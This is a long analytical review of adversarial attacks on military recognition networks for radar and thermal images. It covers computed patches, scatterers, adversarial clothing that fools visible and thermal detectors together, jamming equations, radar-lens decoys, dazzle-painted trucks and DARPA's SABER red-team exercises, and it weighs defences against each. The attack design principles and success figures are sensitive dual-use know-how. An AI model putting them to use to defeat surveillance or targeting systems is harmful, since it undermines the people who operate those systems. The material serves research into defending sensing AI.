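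An attacker could achieve much of this effect without knowing any model. The team also tried four kinds of disturbance generated without using a network, including stripes like those a faulty thermal sensor can produce. The stripes changed 37.0% of the labels, and the other three disturbances changed 28–34%. Knowing a related model therefore added about 12 percentage points to the rate achieved with stripes. This difference somewhat understates the computed pattern's effectiveness, because the pattern altered the images less. In a separate comparison, the stripes changed the average pixel more than four times as much as the pattern did.

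The advantage shrank further on six models that write answers. The computed pattern lowered their accuracy at naming scenes by up to 38.2% in relative terms (from 23.66% to 14.63%), but simulated turbulence or stripes lowered it more on three of the six. Even before the attack, the best model scored only 35.24%.

Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy at identifying infrared cues rose under attack, from 86.59% to 94.43%. Su and colleagues think the model mistook the airflow pattern used in the attack for real signs of heat, such as temperature gradients. Stripes also raised the score, to 93.90%, so the effect does not depend on the airflow pattern.

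The study was entirely digital, and the team leaves a test with real heat sources to future work. Its images are "infrared-style" pictures of places such as beaches, bridges and tennis courts, selected from general collections by file name and other metadata. Results on these images are weak evidence of how well a model would find a vehicle in a military thermal image.

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, put a patch in front of a real camera. Their attacker can see the list of numbers the model uses to summarise each image but not its weights or gradients, which is less than a white-box attacker knows and more than a transfer attacker knows. A search program adjusts the patch, a grid of curved lines, until those numbers no longer resemble the ones for a person. The same patch then goes on every person, whatever their pose.

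In digital tests on 300 images, a patch computed for one CLIP model made it mislabel the person 94.33% of the time. The rate was 5.33% for a random pattern of the same kind, so the patch's design accounts for nearly all of the effect. The patch transferred unevenly to three other CLIP models, fooling them 51.15%, 14.53% and 13.95% of the time. All four models had been adapted to infrared on the same dataset, Infrared-COCO, which consists of artificial infrared images made from ordinary photographs.

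Changing the images weakened the attack far less than changing the model. The same patch, applied to four other infrared data sets, still fooled the model it was built for at least 93% of the time. A defender who can keep the choice of model secret is therefore safer than one who uses a well-known public model unchanged. This dependence on the model also helps explain why the attack lowered the quality of written descriptions and answers across six larger models, since four of them use the CLIP version that proved weakest.

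In the physical test, a volunteer wore cold patches under an outer garment, 6 to 13 m from a thermal camera. The model mislabelled the wearer in 70.76% of frames indoors and 73.96% outdoors. The frames came from one video of about 80–90 seconds in each setting, and the team reports no comparison with a plain patch. The test used the same model for which the team had computed the patch. It was therefore separate from the transfer tests, and the study does not show a real patch fooling a model that the attacker could not examine.

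### What secrecy is worth

Two results suggest that secrecy may offer little protection. RAND's toy network lost 55 points to an attacker who knew nothing about it, and the improved surrogates on SAMPLE came close to 50% without any real images. But transfer tests like these may overstate the attacker's chances, because the networks in them tend to share training images or classes, or to derive from the same earlier network. RAND's attacker and defender classified the same kind of photograph, and the SAMPLE attacker had a matching simulated image for every real one.

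The second view fits the radar evidence better. In the SAMPLE experiments, the attacker succeeded less often each time researchers took away the weights, the real images or the freedom to change any pixel. No test has also taken away the viewing direction, and a real attacker would often lack all four. Secrecy is still a weak defence by itself, because a success rate of 25–35% would be a serious problem for a system that has to recognise thousands of vehicles, and better surrogate models have raised that rate quickly.

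The evidence also suggests that a defender gains least from hiding the network's design, since attacks often work across designs and most systems use one of a few well-known types. Keeping the weights and real radar images secret is much more important. For an attack that uses objects on the ground, the radar's route may be the most important secret, and a military can easily change it before every flight.

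Secrecy also keeps an enemy from knowing how well an attack will transfer, a benefit that success rates do not measure. Researchers can find out by testing the attack on the target model, but an enemy without access cannot. The infrared patch worked on 51% of images with one unfamiliar model and 14% with another, and nothing in the surrogate's results showed in advance which rate to expect. A commander deciding whether to park a valuable vehicle in the open would have to rely on a pattern that had worked only on their own side's computers.

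## Retraining, physical knowledge and second sensors as defences

Secrecy makes an attack harder to prepare, but it leaves the network as easy to fool as before. A defender can also train the network on attacks, build physical knowledge into it, or add a second sensor that the attacker may not have planned for.

### Training against the worst case

The most common defence is adversarial training, which attacks the network while it is still learning. *ARMOR*, which aims to fit SAR recognition onto hardware such as small satellites, uses the standard formula. Training looks for the weights θ that give

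min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where f is the network with weights θ and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for weights that keep even this worst loss small, on average over the training images. In practice the two steps alternate. The program attacks a batch of images, adjusts the weights to classify the altered images correctly, and attacks the next batch using the new weights.

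In the four-pixel tank image, the original weights were +2, −3, +1 and −2, and the attack lowered the total by 0.8, enough to turn "tank" into "truck". Suppose adversarial training changes the weights to +2, −1, 0 and −1. The total for the same image is now 0.9, and the worst change lowers it by only 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0 + 1) = 0.4, so the label stays "tank". But the third pixel now has no effect on the total, and the second and fourth have less. If those pixels help to classify other images, the network will misclassify more of those images even without an attack, which is why adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

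The worst change is easy to calculate for a network that only adds up pixels, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a large deep network. Training therefore relies on an attack such as PGD to find a bad change, and a stronger attack may find a worse one. Training also becomes slow because each step of the attack takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so a 20-step attack multiplies the computation by roughly 20. *ARMOR* notes that adversarially trained networks often need to be wider or deeper, which is a problem on a satellite. Its compression method makes them up to 18.3 times smaller while keeping most of their resistance to PGD.

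### Training on plausible scatterers

The formula protects only against changes that its inner maximum allows. Peng and colleagues tested how much this matters by training the small SAR network AConvNet once on PGD's pixel changes and once on SMGAA's artificial scattering centres. To save time, they trained it on a weak version of SMGAA with one random start and 20 rounds, then tested it against the full attack with 100 starts and 90 rounds. The table gives the accuracy on MSTAR in per cent.

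| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| One scatterer | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| Two scatterers | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| Three scatterers | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| PGD, up to four grey levels | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

Training only on sets of three scatterers reduced clean accuracy by just 0.7 percentage points. It doubled accuracy against a single scatterer and also improved accuracy against two. But the retrained network still misclassified more than half of the targets with three scatterers, and its average confidence in the wrong label fell only from 91.0% to 80.7%. An operator could not have spotted most of these errors by looking for low confidence.

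Training on PGD barely helped against scatterers, and training on scatterers made the network much weaker against PGD. One likely reason is that training on one attack doesn't expose the network to the kind of change the other makes. PGD changed every pixel by at most four grey levels, while a scatterer can change a few pixels by a hundred or more.

Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a network could score very well against PGD and still fail against a few bright points beside a vehicle. Buyers therefore cannot infer robustness to such points from claims that rest on PGD alone, including those in *ARMOR*. A defender worried about both reflectors and intruders would have to train on both kinds of change, a combination Peng and colleagues did not test.

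Peng and colleagues' results are less encouraging than RAND's, whose retrained detector recovered almost completely against the one reflector it had trained on. Peng and colleagues appear to have computed new scatterers against each retrained network, which is a harder and more realistic test. However, the scatterers were simulated, and the attacker knew the finished image.

### Teaching a detector what is usually warmer

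A defender can use the relative brightness of objects in thermal images. The grey levels of a car and a person change with the weather, but the same one is usually brighter by day, at dusk and under cloud. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses these orderings to guide adversarial training.

For each training image, their program calculates the average grey level of the background and of each class of object, using the human-drawn boxes, and ranks them from darkest to brightest. It then does the same with the boxes that the detector predicts. To compare the two rankings it uses Spearman's rank correlation,

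ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

where K is the number of items ranked and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings agree and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With four items, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8.

The program can't train the network on ρ directly, because a ranking changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Instead it multiplies each image's ordinary training loss by a weight,

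w = 1 − log(0.5ρ + 1)

An image with the correct order gets a weight of 0.59 and one with the reverse order gets 1.69, so the reversed image counts almost three times as much. A second weight is larger for images whose orderings are reliable. If cars are brighter than people in 90% of images and darker in 10%, the reliability of that pair is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This second weight only varies between about 0.95 and 1.06, so it has much less influence.

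Zhao and colleagues tested six detectors. The table gives mean average precision on M³FD, a set of 4,200 street images with six classes, first on clean images and then under a version of PGD that attacks both the labels and the box positions. The middle column shows results for SALC, an earlier method that combines adversarial training with changes to the network, and the last column shows results for SALC with the heat orderings added.

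| Detector | Ordinary training | SALC | SALC with heat orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 71.3 / 8.9 | 66.4 / 36.3 | 68.5 / 37.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 78.3 / 13.8 | 67.6 / 56.7 | 72.4 / 61.9 |
| YOLOv8 | 81.6 / 11.8 | 71.2 / 61.3 | 73.9 / 69.9 |
| DINO | 86.9 / 15.3 | 74.4 / 63.7 | 81.6 / 69.8 |
| EFLNet | 88.1 / 6.4 | 80.2 / 63.6 | 82.6 / 66.1 |
| InfMAE | 84.7 / 12.7 | 76.3 / 67.1 | 80.4 / 68.9 |

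SALC provides most of the protection, and the orderings add between 0.8 and 8.6 points under attack. They also recover part of the clean accuracy that SALC loses. The paper reports that its method improves clean accuracy, but mostly relative to other adversarially trained detectors. All six detectors in the table did better on clean images after ordinary training.

The first four detectors also improved on two other data sets. Under the same attack, the orderings raised YOLOv8's score from 45.2 to 52.9 on FLIR-ADAS, which has 15 classes, and from 50.5 to 56.6 on KAIST, which contains little except pedestrians and background. EFLNet and InfMAE, the two detectors designed for infrared, were tested only on M³FD.

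It is less clear that the physics explains the improvement. Zhao and colleagues argue that the method works better when there are more classes to order, but for three of the four detectors, the average gain over SALC was smallest on FLIR-ADAS, the data set with the most classes. On KAIST, which has essentially one ordering to learn (person against background), the gain for those three detectors was still 5 to 8 points. A detector that draws its boxes badly will also tend to get the order wrong, so the method may work partly by giving more weight to difficult images. Training with scrambled orderings would help separate the two effects.

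The method helped much less against patches. Zhao and colleagues inserted the shaped insulating patch that Wei, Yu and Huang had designed in 2023 into images from FLIR-ADAS, and attacked YOLOv8. The patch succeeded 65.6% of the time against the method and about 71.4% against SALC alone. They describe this as a test of a physical attack, but no camera recorded a real patch. The small improvement resembles Peng and colleagues' result for radar, since both defences were trained on faint pixel changes and then tested on a change concentrated in one place.

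A faint pattern that brightens some pixels and darkens others hardly changes an object's average grey level, so it preserves the grey-level order the defence relies on. But a large cold patch or a set of low-emissivity stickers can lower the average enough to reverse that order. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that extreme temperatures, or a hot object in front of the target, could also change the order.

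### Raising an alarm

A network that can't resist an attack might still warn someone about it. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, use a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. The program classifies the same image many times, drawing new weights each time, and measures how much the answers disagree:

I = H(average of the answers) − average of H(each answer)

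Here each answer is a set of class probabilities, and H is its entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread. Suppose one draw gives 90% for "tank" and 10% for "truck", and another gives the reverse. The average is 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each answer has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so I is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both draws had given 50–50, I would be zero. The measure is therefore high when plausible versions of the network give different answers for the same image, which should happen more often with images unlike those in training.

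On MSTAR, with one to three simulated scatterers on the vehicle, the method detected 66–86% of the attacked images at a false alarm rate of 10% on clean images, and 81–92% at a rate of 20%. Its map of the pixels that most influenced the label marked 69–94% of the scatterers and could show an analyst where to look.

If 10 of 1,000 images contain an attack, the method at its stricter setting would raise about 99 false alarms and catch seven to nine attacks, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. The method would therefore be more useful for choosing between two readings of an important target than for screening every image. Ye and colleagues also tested scatterers designed only to change the label. An attacker who knew about the alarm could search for scatterers that change the label and keep the disagreement low, so the method should next be tested against such a search.

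For infrared, Zhao and colleagues cite DIFFender, which finds suspicious regions and restores them with an image generator, and POD, which trains detectors on images with random patches. Their comparison did not include either defence.

A certified defence would go further and prove that no change within a stated limit can alter the label. The retrained toy network has such a guarantee, because its total of 0.9 can fall by at most 0.4. Peng, Zhao and Ye and their colleagues measured performance against particular attacks, so a better attack could overturn their results. A useful certificate for radar would also have to cover the right kinds of change. A limit of a few grey levels per pixel does not cover reflectors, and a guarantee against them would have to account for their possible sizes, positions and directions, as well as the radar's own position and direction.

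### Combining two sensors

The argument for a second sensor is that different sensors respond to different properties. A printed pattern changes how cloth reflects visible light but hardly changes its emissivity, so the cloth looks plain in a thermal image. Insulation hidden inside a coat changes the thermal image but not the visible one. RAND made the same argument for cameras and radar.

How much a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose a thermal pattern makes the thermal detector miss its wearer 80% of the time, while a separate visible-light detector misses the same person 5% of the time. If the system reports anything that either detector finds, and their errors are independent, it misses the wearer 4% of the time. If it reports only what both find, it misses the wearer 81% of the time, slightly worse than the thermal detector alone. The first rule misses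 fewer hidden objects, but it also reports both detectors' false alarms, so a decoy has to fool only one of them.

Many systems combine data from both bands before making a decision. Early fusion merges the two images, middle fusion merges the features the network extracts from each, and late fusion merges the two sets of detections. These systems can recognise people in conditions where one camera performs poorly. But during training they may come to rely more on one band, so it is hard to predict from their design how they will respond when one band is misleading.

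### Clothing that misleads two cameras

The argument for combining sensors depends on an attacker preparing for only one of them. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, designed clothing to defeat visible and thermal detection together. Each part of the surface carries either a printed colour or a low-emissivity film. The two patterns compete for space because the film's colour cannot be chosen and the printed fabric still shows the wearer's natural warmth. The team used a program to design both patterns at once on a three-dimensional model of a person, viewed from all sides.

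In a real-world trial, five volunteers wore the clothing indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, at distances of 2 to 15 m and from every angle. The team filmed 116 videos and sampled 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each detector missed the person. The last two columns give results for separate YOLOv11 detectors, one for visible images and one for thermal.

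| Clothing | Early fusion | Middle fusion | Late fusion | Visible only | Thermal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.2 | 19.6 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Random pattern | 15.6 | 21.5 | 15.3 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Older two-band patch | 33.4 | 33.3 | 27.6 | 21.0 | 22.2 |
| Computed pattern | 73.5 | 76.5 | 79.2 | 61.2 | 64.4 |

The random pattern had almost no effect, so the design caused nearly all of the difference between the computed clothing and ordinary clothes. This is good evidence that a second camera is not enough to stop a prepared attacker. The average success rate was 71.0%, well below the 99.6% in simulation, which is another sign that simulated rates are too high.

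The three fused detectors missed the wearer more often than either of the separate ones. They are different designs, so fusion may not be the cause, but the result contradicts the idea that fused detectors are automatically safer. Two separate detectors could do better still if the system accepted a detection from either. The rates in the table imply that the clothing would hide its wearer from both in 26% to 61% of cases, depending on how often the two fail together. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 39%, and a second sensor would still be worth having even against clothing designed to fool both.

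The team apparently designed each pattern for the detector it faced, with full knowledge of that detector. In simulation, patterns made for one of the fused detectors hid the wearer from the pair of YOLOv11 detectors at most 1% of the time. But one pattern designed against all four systems also fooled four others that the design program had not used, at rates from 76.4% to 99.0%. As with radar, keeping the choice of network secret helps much less if the attacker designs for several networks.

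Zhu and colleagues also tried eight existing defences, including adversarial training, image compression and three methods designed to find or remove patches. The clothing still succeeded at least 70% of the time against each one. The paper cites a 2014 method for adversarial training that uses faint pixel changes, so the result does not show how a detector trained on pictures of the clothing would perform.

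*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* describes a second garment, with a hidden pattern that appears within 50 seconds when a built-in heater warms the fabric. The paper reports a success rate above 80% in physical tests across both bands.

### Materials that look alike but emit differently

The evidence for vehicles comes from simulation. Huang and colleagues designed MEC-Patch by choosing from a library of 26 industrial materials, and deliberately included materials whose colour does not predict their emissivity. Two materials can look equally dark to an ordinary camera while one appears cold and the other hot to a thermal camera. This gives an attacker more freedom than the clothing does, because choosing a thermal value does not determine the colour.

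On images from three data sets, MEC-Patch's simulated patches fooled five detectors 64.1–86.1% of the time, compared with 1.9–16.5% for random patches. The patches could cover up to 30% of the box around the vehicle, which is a large area to disguise. When the team replaced the material model with a simple guess at infrared brightness, success in the infrared fell from 77–78% to 16–17%. Their model leaves out reflected heat, and they did not build the patch or test any defence against it. The results suggest that an attack on both bands could work on vehicles, but they are much weaker evidence than the clothing trial.

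The patch may also be detectable, because a surface that looks uniform in visible light but has a sharp chequered pattern in the infrared is unusual. Huang and colleagues say this contradiction disrupts the fused detectors. A separate program could compare the two images and flag such areas, but it would have to tolerate ordinary differences between the bands, such as a hot exhaust or sun-warmed paint.

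Neither the clothing trial nor MEC-Patch included radar, so they provide little evidence about systems that combine thermal images with SAR. A metal panel reflects microwaves with or without a thin low-emissivity sticker, so the sticker should hardly change the radar image, and the radar could still recognise a vehicle that the thermal detector had missed. But this independence could also help an attacker who prepares for both sensors. The printed and thermal parts of the clothing have to share the same surface, whereas a corner reflector beside a vehicle takes no space from a thermal pattern on its panels. The attacker's main difficulty would be making both attacks work at once, from the directions and at the times that each sensor observes the vehicle. Testing this would require thermal and radar images of the same altered vehicle.

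### When the attacker adapts

Retraining has not yet been shown to stop adversarial attacks reliably. Peng and colleagues come closest to a fair test of it, and their attack still succeeded more than half the time with three scatterers. Zhao and colleagues' detectors held up well against the kind of attack they had trained on but poorly against a patch. The clothing trial instead tested a new attack against older defences, and the defenders had no chance to learn from it. A complete test would let attackers and defenders respond to each other several times.

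Such a contest might favour the defender when the attack needs a real object. Zhao and colleagues report that training YOLOv8 with their method takes about nine hours on one graphics card, slightly less than the lowest estimate for making one insulating garment of the 2022 kind. The defender can also copy one retrained network to every sensor, while the attacker has to issue the new design to everyone who needs it. This advantage depends on having pictures of the attack, or on guessing it well enough to simulate it in advance. A wrong guess can make the network more vulnerable to other attacks. In Peng and colleagues' table, training a network on scatterers cut its accuracy against PGD to a third.

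## What an opponent could use instead: decoys, jamming and camouflage

A defender can retrain a network in hours, so an opponent who relies on a computed pattern may have to keep replacing it. Older methods of deception need no knowledge of the network. Netting over a tank or a dummy parked beside it can mislead both analysts and software. As Zhang and colleagues at RAND argued, radar jamming can also mislead both. A computed pattern is worth preparing only if it does something these methods can't or does the same job more cheaply.

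### False echoes from a transmitter

A deception jammer receives the radar's pulse, stores a copy, alters it and sends it back, so that the radar records an object that isn't there. Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, describe each false echo as an altered copy of the pulse s:

A · s(t − τ) · exp(j(2πft + φ))

Here t is time, A is the strength of the echo, τ the added delay, f a shift in frequency, φ a shift in phase and j the square root of −1. The delay sets the false object's apparent distance, and a delay of one microsecond puts it 150 m behind the jammer. The frequency shift imitates movement toward or away from the radar and, in a SAR image, displaces the object along the flight path. The false echo only has to pass the radar's detection threshold, so it can be weaker than the echo of the real target. A noise jammer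 needs much more power because it has to mask real echoes.

Since the 1990s, jammers have used digital memories that replay a radar pulse almost perfectly. *Anti-jamming Method for SAR Using Joint Waveform Modulation and Azimuth Mismatched Filtering*, a 2023 paper on removing false targets from SAR images, describes the replayed signal as basically the same as a real target's echo and therefore hard for traditional methods to identify. A convincing false tank would still need a cluster of these echoes, one for each bright point of the tank's image.

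SAR is harder to deceive than most radars, as Calatrava and colleagues note, because it combines echoes over a long time and corrects precisely for the aircraft's movement. In the flight that Lemeire and colleagues simulated, the aircraft flies a 260 m path past an object 5 km away. Each pulse's round trip is 3.38 m longer at either end of the path than in the middle. For an object 150 m farther away, the difference is only 3.28 m, and the processor uses this difference to focus each object. If a jammer at the nearer object only delays every pulse by a microsecond, its false object appears 150 m farther away but keeps the 3.38 m difference. The resulting error of up to 10 cm, about three wavelengths, smears the false object over roughly 8 m in an image with a resolution of 0.3 m.

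To avoid the smear, the jammer's operator has to know where the radar is and how it is moving. Some of the methods that Calatrava and colleagues survey locate the radar by comparing when its pulse reaches each of several linked receivers. The operator needs to know a lot about the radar but, unlike someone who places reflectors in a computed arrangement, doesn't need to know anything about the recognition network.

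*Photonic chip-based Reconfigurable Radar Compound Jamming Signal Generator* (2025) shows the effect of jamming in simulated SAR images. One jamming method surrounded a single point target with a regular grid of false targets. Combining two methods made the false targets denser and could shift the whole cluster ahead of the real target or behind it. An analyst would be unlikely to mistake a regular grid for a column of vehicles, but might still be unable to pick out the real target.

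Defenders can also counter false echoes. A radar can vary its pulses so that a stored copy of an old one no longer matches. A second receiver elsewhere can also help, because the false echoes all come from the jammer and may not line up with the positions they imitate. A jammer also reveals its presence by transmitting, unlike a net or a reflector.

### Decoys with radar lenses

Russia's attacks on Ukraine provide the clearest wartime example of a cheap object made to look like a valuable one. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes two unarmed drones that Russia has sent alongside armed ones since 2024, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball whose material bends radio waves more strongly toward the centre. The lens focuses an incoming pulse on its far side, where a reflecting surface sends it back toward the radar. For an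 ideal lens of radius r, the peak radar cross-section is

σ = 4π³r⁴ / λ²

At 9.6 GHz, a lens with a radius of 10 cm has a radar cross-section of 12.7 m², about 400 times that of a metal sphere of the same size. A corner reflector can match this, but only within a limited cone, while a lens works over a much wider range of directions. This wider coverage suits a drone, which air-defence radars may illuminate from many sides. According to Maurin, the decoys' radar signature is close enough to that of an armed Shahed or Geran drone for defenders to treat them as a threat.

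He cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in these attacks, and puts their price below $10,000. A Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. The decoy's cost advantage depends on what the defender fires at it. A $500,000 missile costs 50 times as much as a $10,000 decoy, but one of the $2,500 interceptor drones that Ukraine has developed costs a quarter as much as the decoy.

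This is good evidence that a simple reflector can put an enemy at a disadvantage in war, but it concerns air-defence radars and the people who use them. Maurin writes that the effect of deception on automated classifiers is his own proposal, which he has not observed. He also founded a company that develops decoys, so he has an interest in the idea. He expects a system trained on confirmed examples to learn to label a known fake, so decoys may face the same cycle of retraining as computed patterns. Even a decoy that the software correctly rejects might use up some of the software's capacity or an analyst's time.

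Deception can cost even less when its target is a person. In January 2025, at a command post in Pokrovsk, Maurin made a fake radio call, pretending to be in a trench and asking for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker to check. The call revealed who held the trench, which no change to a sensor's image could have done.

### Branches, nets and a detector

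Ordinary camouflage can also disrupt a network, even if nobody designed it to do so. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on photographs of vehicles without camouflage to find and name 15 types of military vehicle. Its performance fell substantially when they tested it on 303 photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage, which aims to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor.

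Most of the vehicles remained clearly visible, because the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground. The main difficulty was telling the types apart, since six of the seven types in the camouflage test share features such as a turret, barrel and tracks, and the camouflage covered the details that distinguish them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a net would hide a vehicle from a drone.

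The team also tested a defence by using image-editing models to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs, then training the detector on both the original and edited images. This raised mean average precision by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. Multispectral camouflage was harder to imitate, and the gain was 4.4 points after the team adapted an editing model with 14 pairs of example images. Covering parts of the vehicles with plain black bars helped less than adding realistic camouflage.

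The detector never trained on a real photograph of a camouflaged vehicle, so a defender may be able to prepare for a disguise before meeting it, at least in visible light. The RAND team got a similar result by retraining against a simulated reflector, but the defenders in that case already knew exactly what the reflector would look like.

### What a computed pattern could add

A computed pattern may conceal more with the same amount of material. In the best-controlled clothing trial, insulating pieces hid their wearers about three times as often when their positions were computed as when they were random. But HOTCOLD Block's computed layout did no better than a random one once its blocks covered more of the body. Computing the pattern helps when material or space is scarce, so it is less useful for a parked vehicle under a large net than for a moving one, whose crew must keep hatches and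 sensors clear.

Another possible advantage of a computed pattern is that people may notice it less. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a method that alters a vehicle's appearance to fool a detector while matching other parts of the image. In a user study, participants chose which of several methods best matched those reference areas, and they consistently judged the new one stealthier. The other methods were earlier attacks, however, and an opponent would want a comparison with standard military paint or a net. The participants also saw edited images, not painted vehicles.

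An adversarial pattern might also make the software report a specific wrong label. A camouflage net makes a missile launcher harder to identify but doesn't control what the software reports instead. A decoy does, but it makes a cheap object look like a valuable one. Someone protecting a launcher would rather have the software report an ordinary truck, so that nobody looks again. Zheng and colleagues have tried to cause specific wrong labels in SAR networks without access to the networks. The thermal trials on people and cars measured whether a detector missed its target, so they don't show that a real object can produce a particular wrong label.

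### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began reporting new paint patterns on Russian military trucks. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes at least two designs, painted in white over the usual dark green of Ural and KAMAZ trucks. One has roughly straight stripes like a zebra's, and another has swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the truck, including the wheels and tyres. They resemble the dazzle paint that Britain's Royal Navy introduced in 1917 to make a ship's distance and course harder to judge through a periscope.

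The zebra stripes on Russian trucks in Ukraine were probably meant to hinder drone targeting, but this is an inference. One Russian military blogger described them as an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, said the aim was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting". Ukraine was using AI-assisted drones against Russian supply trucks at the time.

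In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys, who works on navigation and machine vision at the University of Texas at Austin, explained that painted stripes could push a truck "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer looks like the images the network learned from. He added in the laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, so the software may not recognise them.

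Unlike someone who computes an adversarial example, someone who paints a truck to look unusual can only hope that the network will fail to recognise it. In the trial of thermal stickers on two real cars, random shapes rarely hid a car, although in digital tests they doubled an older detector's miss rate. The effect of the stripes therefore probably depends on which detector a drone carries. No published evidence suggests that anyone optimised the stripes against a network.

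The trucks had a precedent in Russia's use of old tyres to cover parked bombers, which began around August 2023. According to Newdick, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on an aircraft's wings make it hard for many computer vision models to identify it as a plane. She gave no figures, but her example shows that at least one senior US official took this kind of improvised disguise seriously.

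Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* in June 2026 that AI specialists expected the stripes, like any vivid pattern, to stop working soon. Humphreys described a cycle in which Ukraine retrains its software on thousands of images of striped vehicles, Russia changes the paint, and Ukraine starts again. The camouflage experiment by Stein and colleagues suggests that the cycle could be faster, because whoever trains the software could add stripes to existing photographs instead of collecting new ones. Newdick points out that a drone could learn to search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. But he says it is unclear how hard it would be to keep up with an endless supply of new patterns.

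Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who leads a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint "will not prevent us in any way" from burning the trucks, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). An officer at war has good reason to say this whether or not it is true. He may also be right even if the paint works against software, because people still fly most battlefield drones, and a striped truck is easier for a person to spot. Newdick thinks the paint is probably meant for when a drone is searching for targets by itself.

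In *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), the British defence research institute RUSI says the effect of the zebra pattern depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on how a drone combines its ordinary camera with a thermal one. It also depends on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature or comes with separate thermal camouflage. According to UNITED24 Media, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express went further and said the pattern would not affect thermal sensors.

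White and green paint can have nearly the same emissivity, so at night white and green stripes should almost vanish in a thermal image. On a sunny day they would probably be visible, because the green paint absorbs more energy. If a dark green panel settles 40 °C above air temperature, a white one that absorbs a third as much sunlight settles only about 13 °C above it. Heat would spread only about 6 cm sideways through a steel panel a millimetre thick, so broad stripes would show up clearly. It is unclear whether they would confuse a thermal detector, and a drone that searches at night would avoid the problem.

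No measurement of the paint's effect appears to have been published by early December 2026. Videos of burning striped trucks can't show whether the paint works, since a drone that fails to detect a truck records no strike. A fair test would present striped and plain trucks of the same model to the same detector, at the same distances and in the same light. Results for ordinary cameras would still be weak evidence about SAR, because paint, like a thin thermal sticker, hardly changes a vehicle's radar echo.

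### DARPA's SABER exercises

DARPA says the risk to military AI is largely unknown, and it designed SABER to test whole systems outdoors. Bastian's call for proposals describes two exercises, each with four experiments over nine months. In the first, a ground vehicle drives itself to a destination while the red team, which plays the enemy, tries to lower the vehicle's average speed. In the second, the red team tries to make autonomous drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes.

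The call says that the ground vehicle will probably carry optical, thermal, satellite navigation, lidar and radar sensors, and that the drones will probably carry optical and thermal sensors. Bastian's slides list the drones' thermal camera as optional. Neither document lists SAR. SABER could therefore produce field evidence about attacks on thermal cameras, but it isn't set up to determine whether reflectors fool SAR recognition.

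The red team receives no passwords, network weights or hidden access to sensors in advance, but it may try to steal the weights through a cyberattack and use them to design a better physical attack. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the experiments will compare several levels of access, from white-box through grey-box (partial knowledge) and black-box to "hidden-box", which presumably means that the team can't even query the network. This would extend RAND's graded experiment from ordinary photographs to military equipment. The red team will also face several sensors at once and a person supervising the system, and the experiments will examine how noticeable the attacks are.

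SABER's main score can compare a computed pattern with a simpler trick. It is

1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

where P is the system's performance under attack as a fraction of its normal performance, and T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights θ add up to 1 and reflect what matters in a given operation. A higher score means a more effective attack. The table gives an invented example in which a computed pattern halves a vehicle's speed, while a simple decoy lowers it by 30% but is much quicker and cheaper.

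| Attack | P | T | C | Score, equal weights | Score, 80% of weight on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed pattern | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Simple decoy | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The decoy is the better choice unless performance matters more than time and cost, in which case the pattern is better. RAND and the attack researchers could therefore agree on every measurement but disagree about which attack an enemy would choose.

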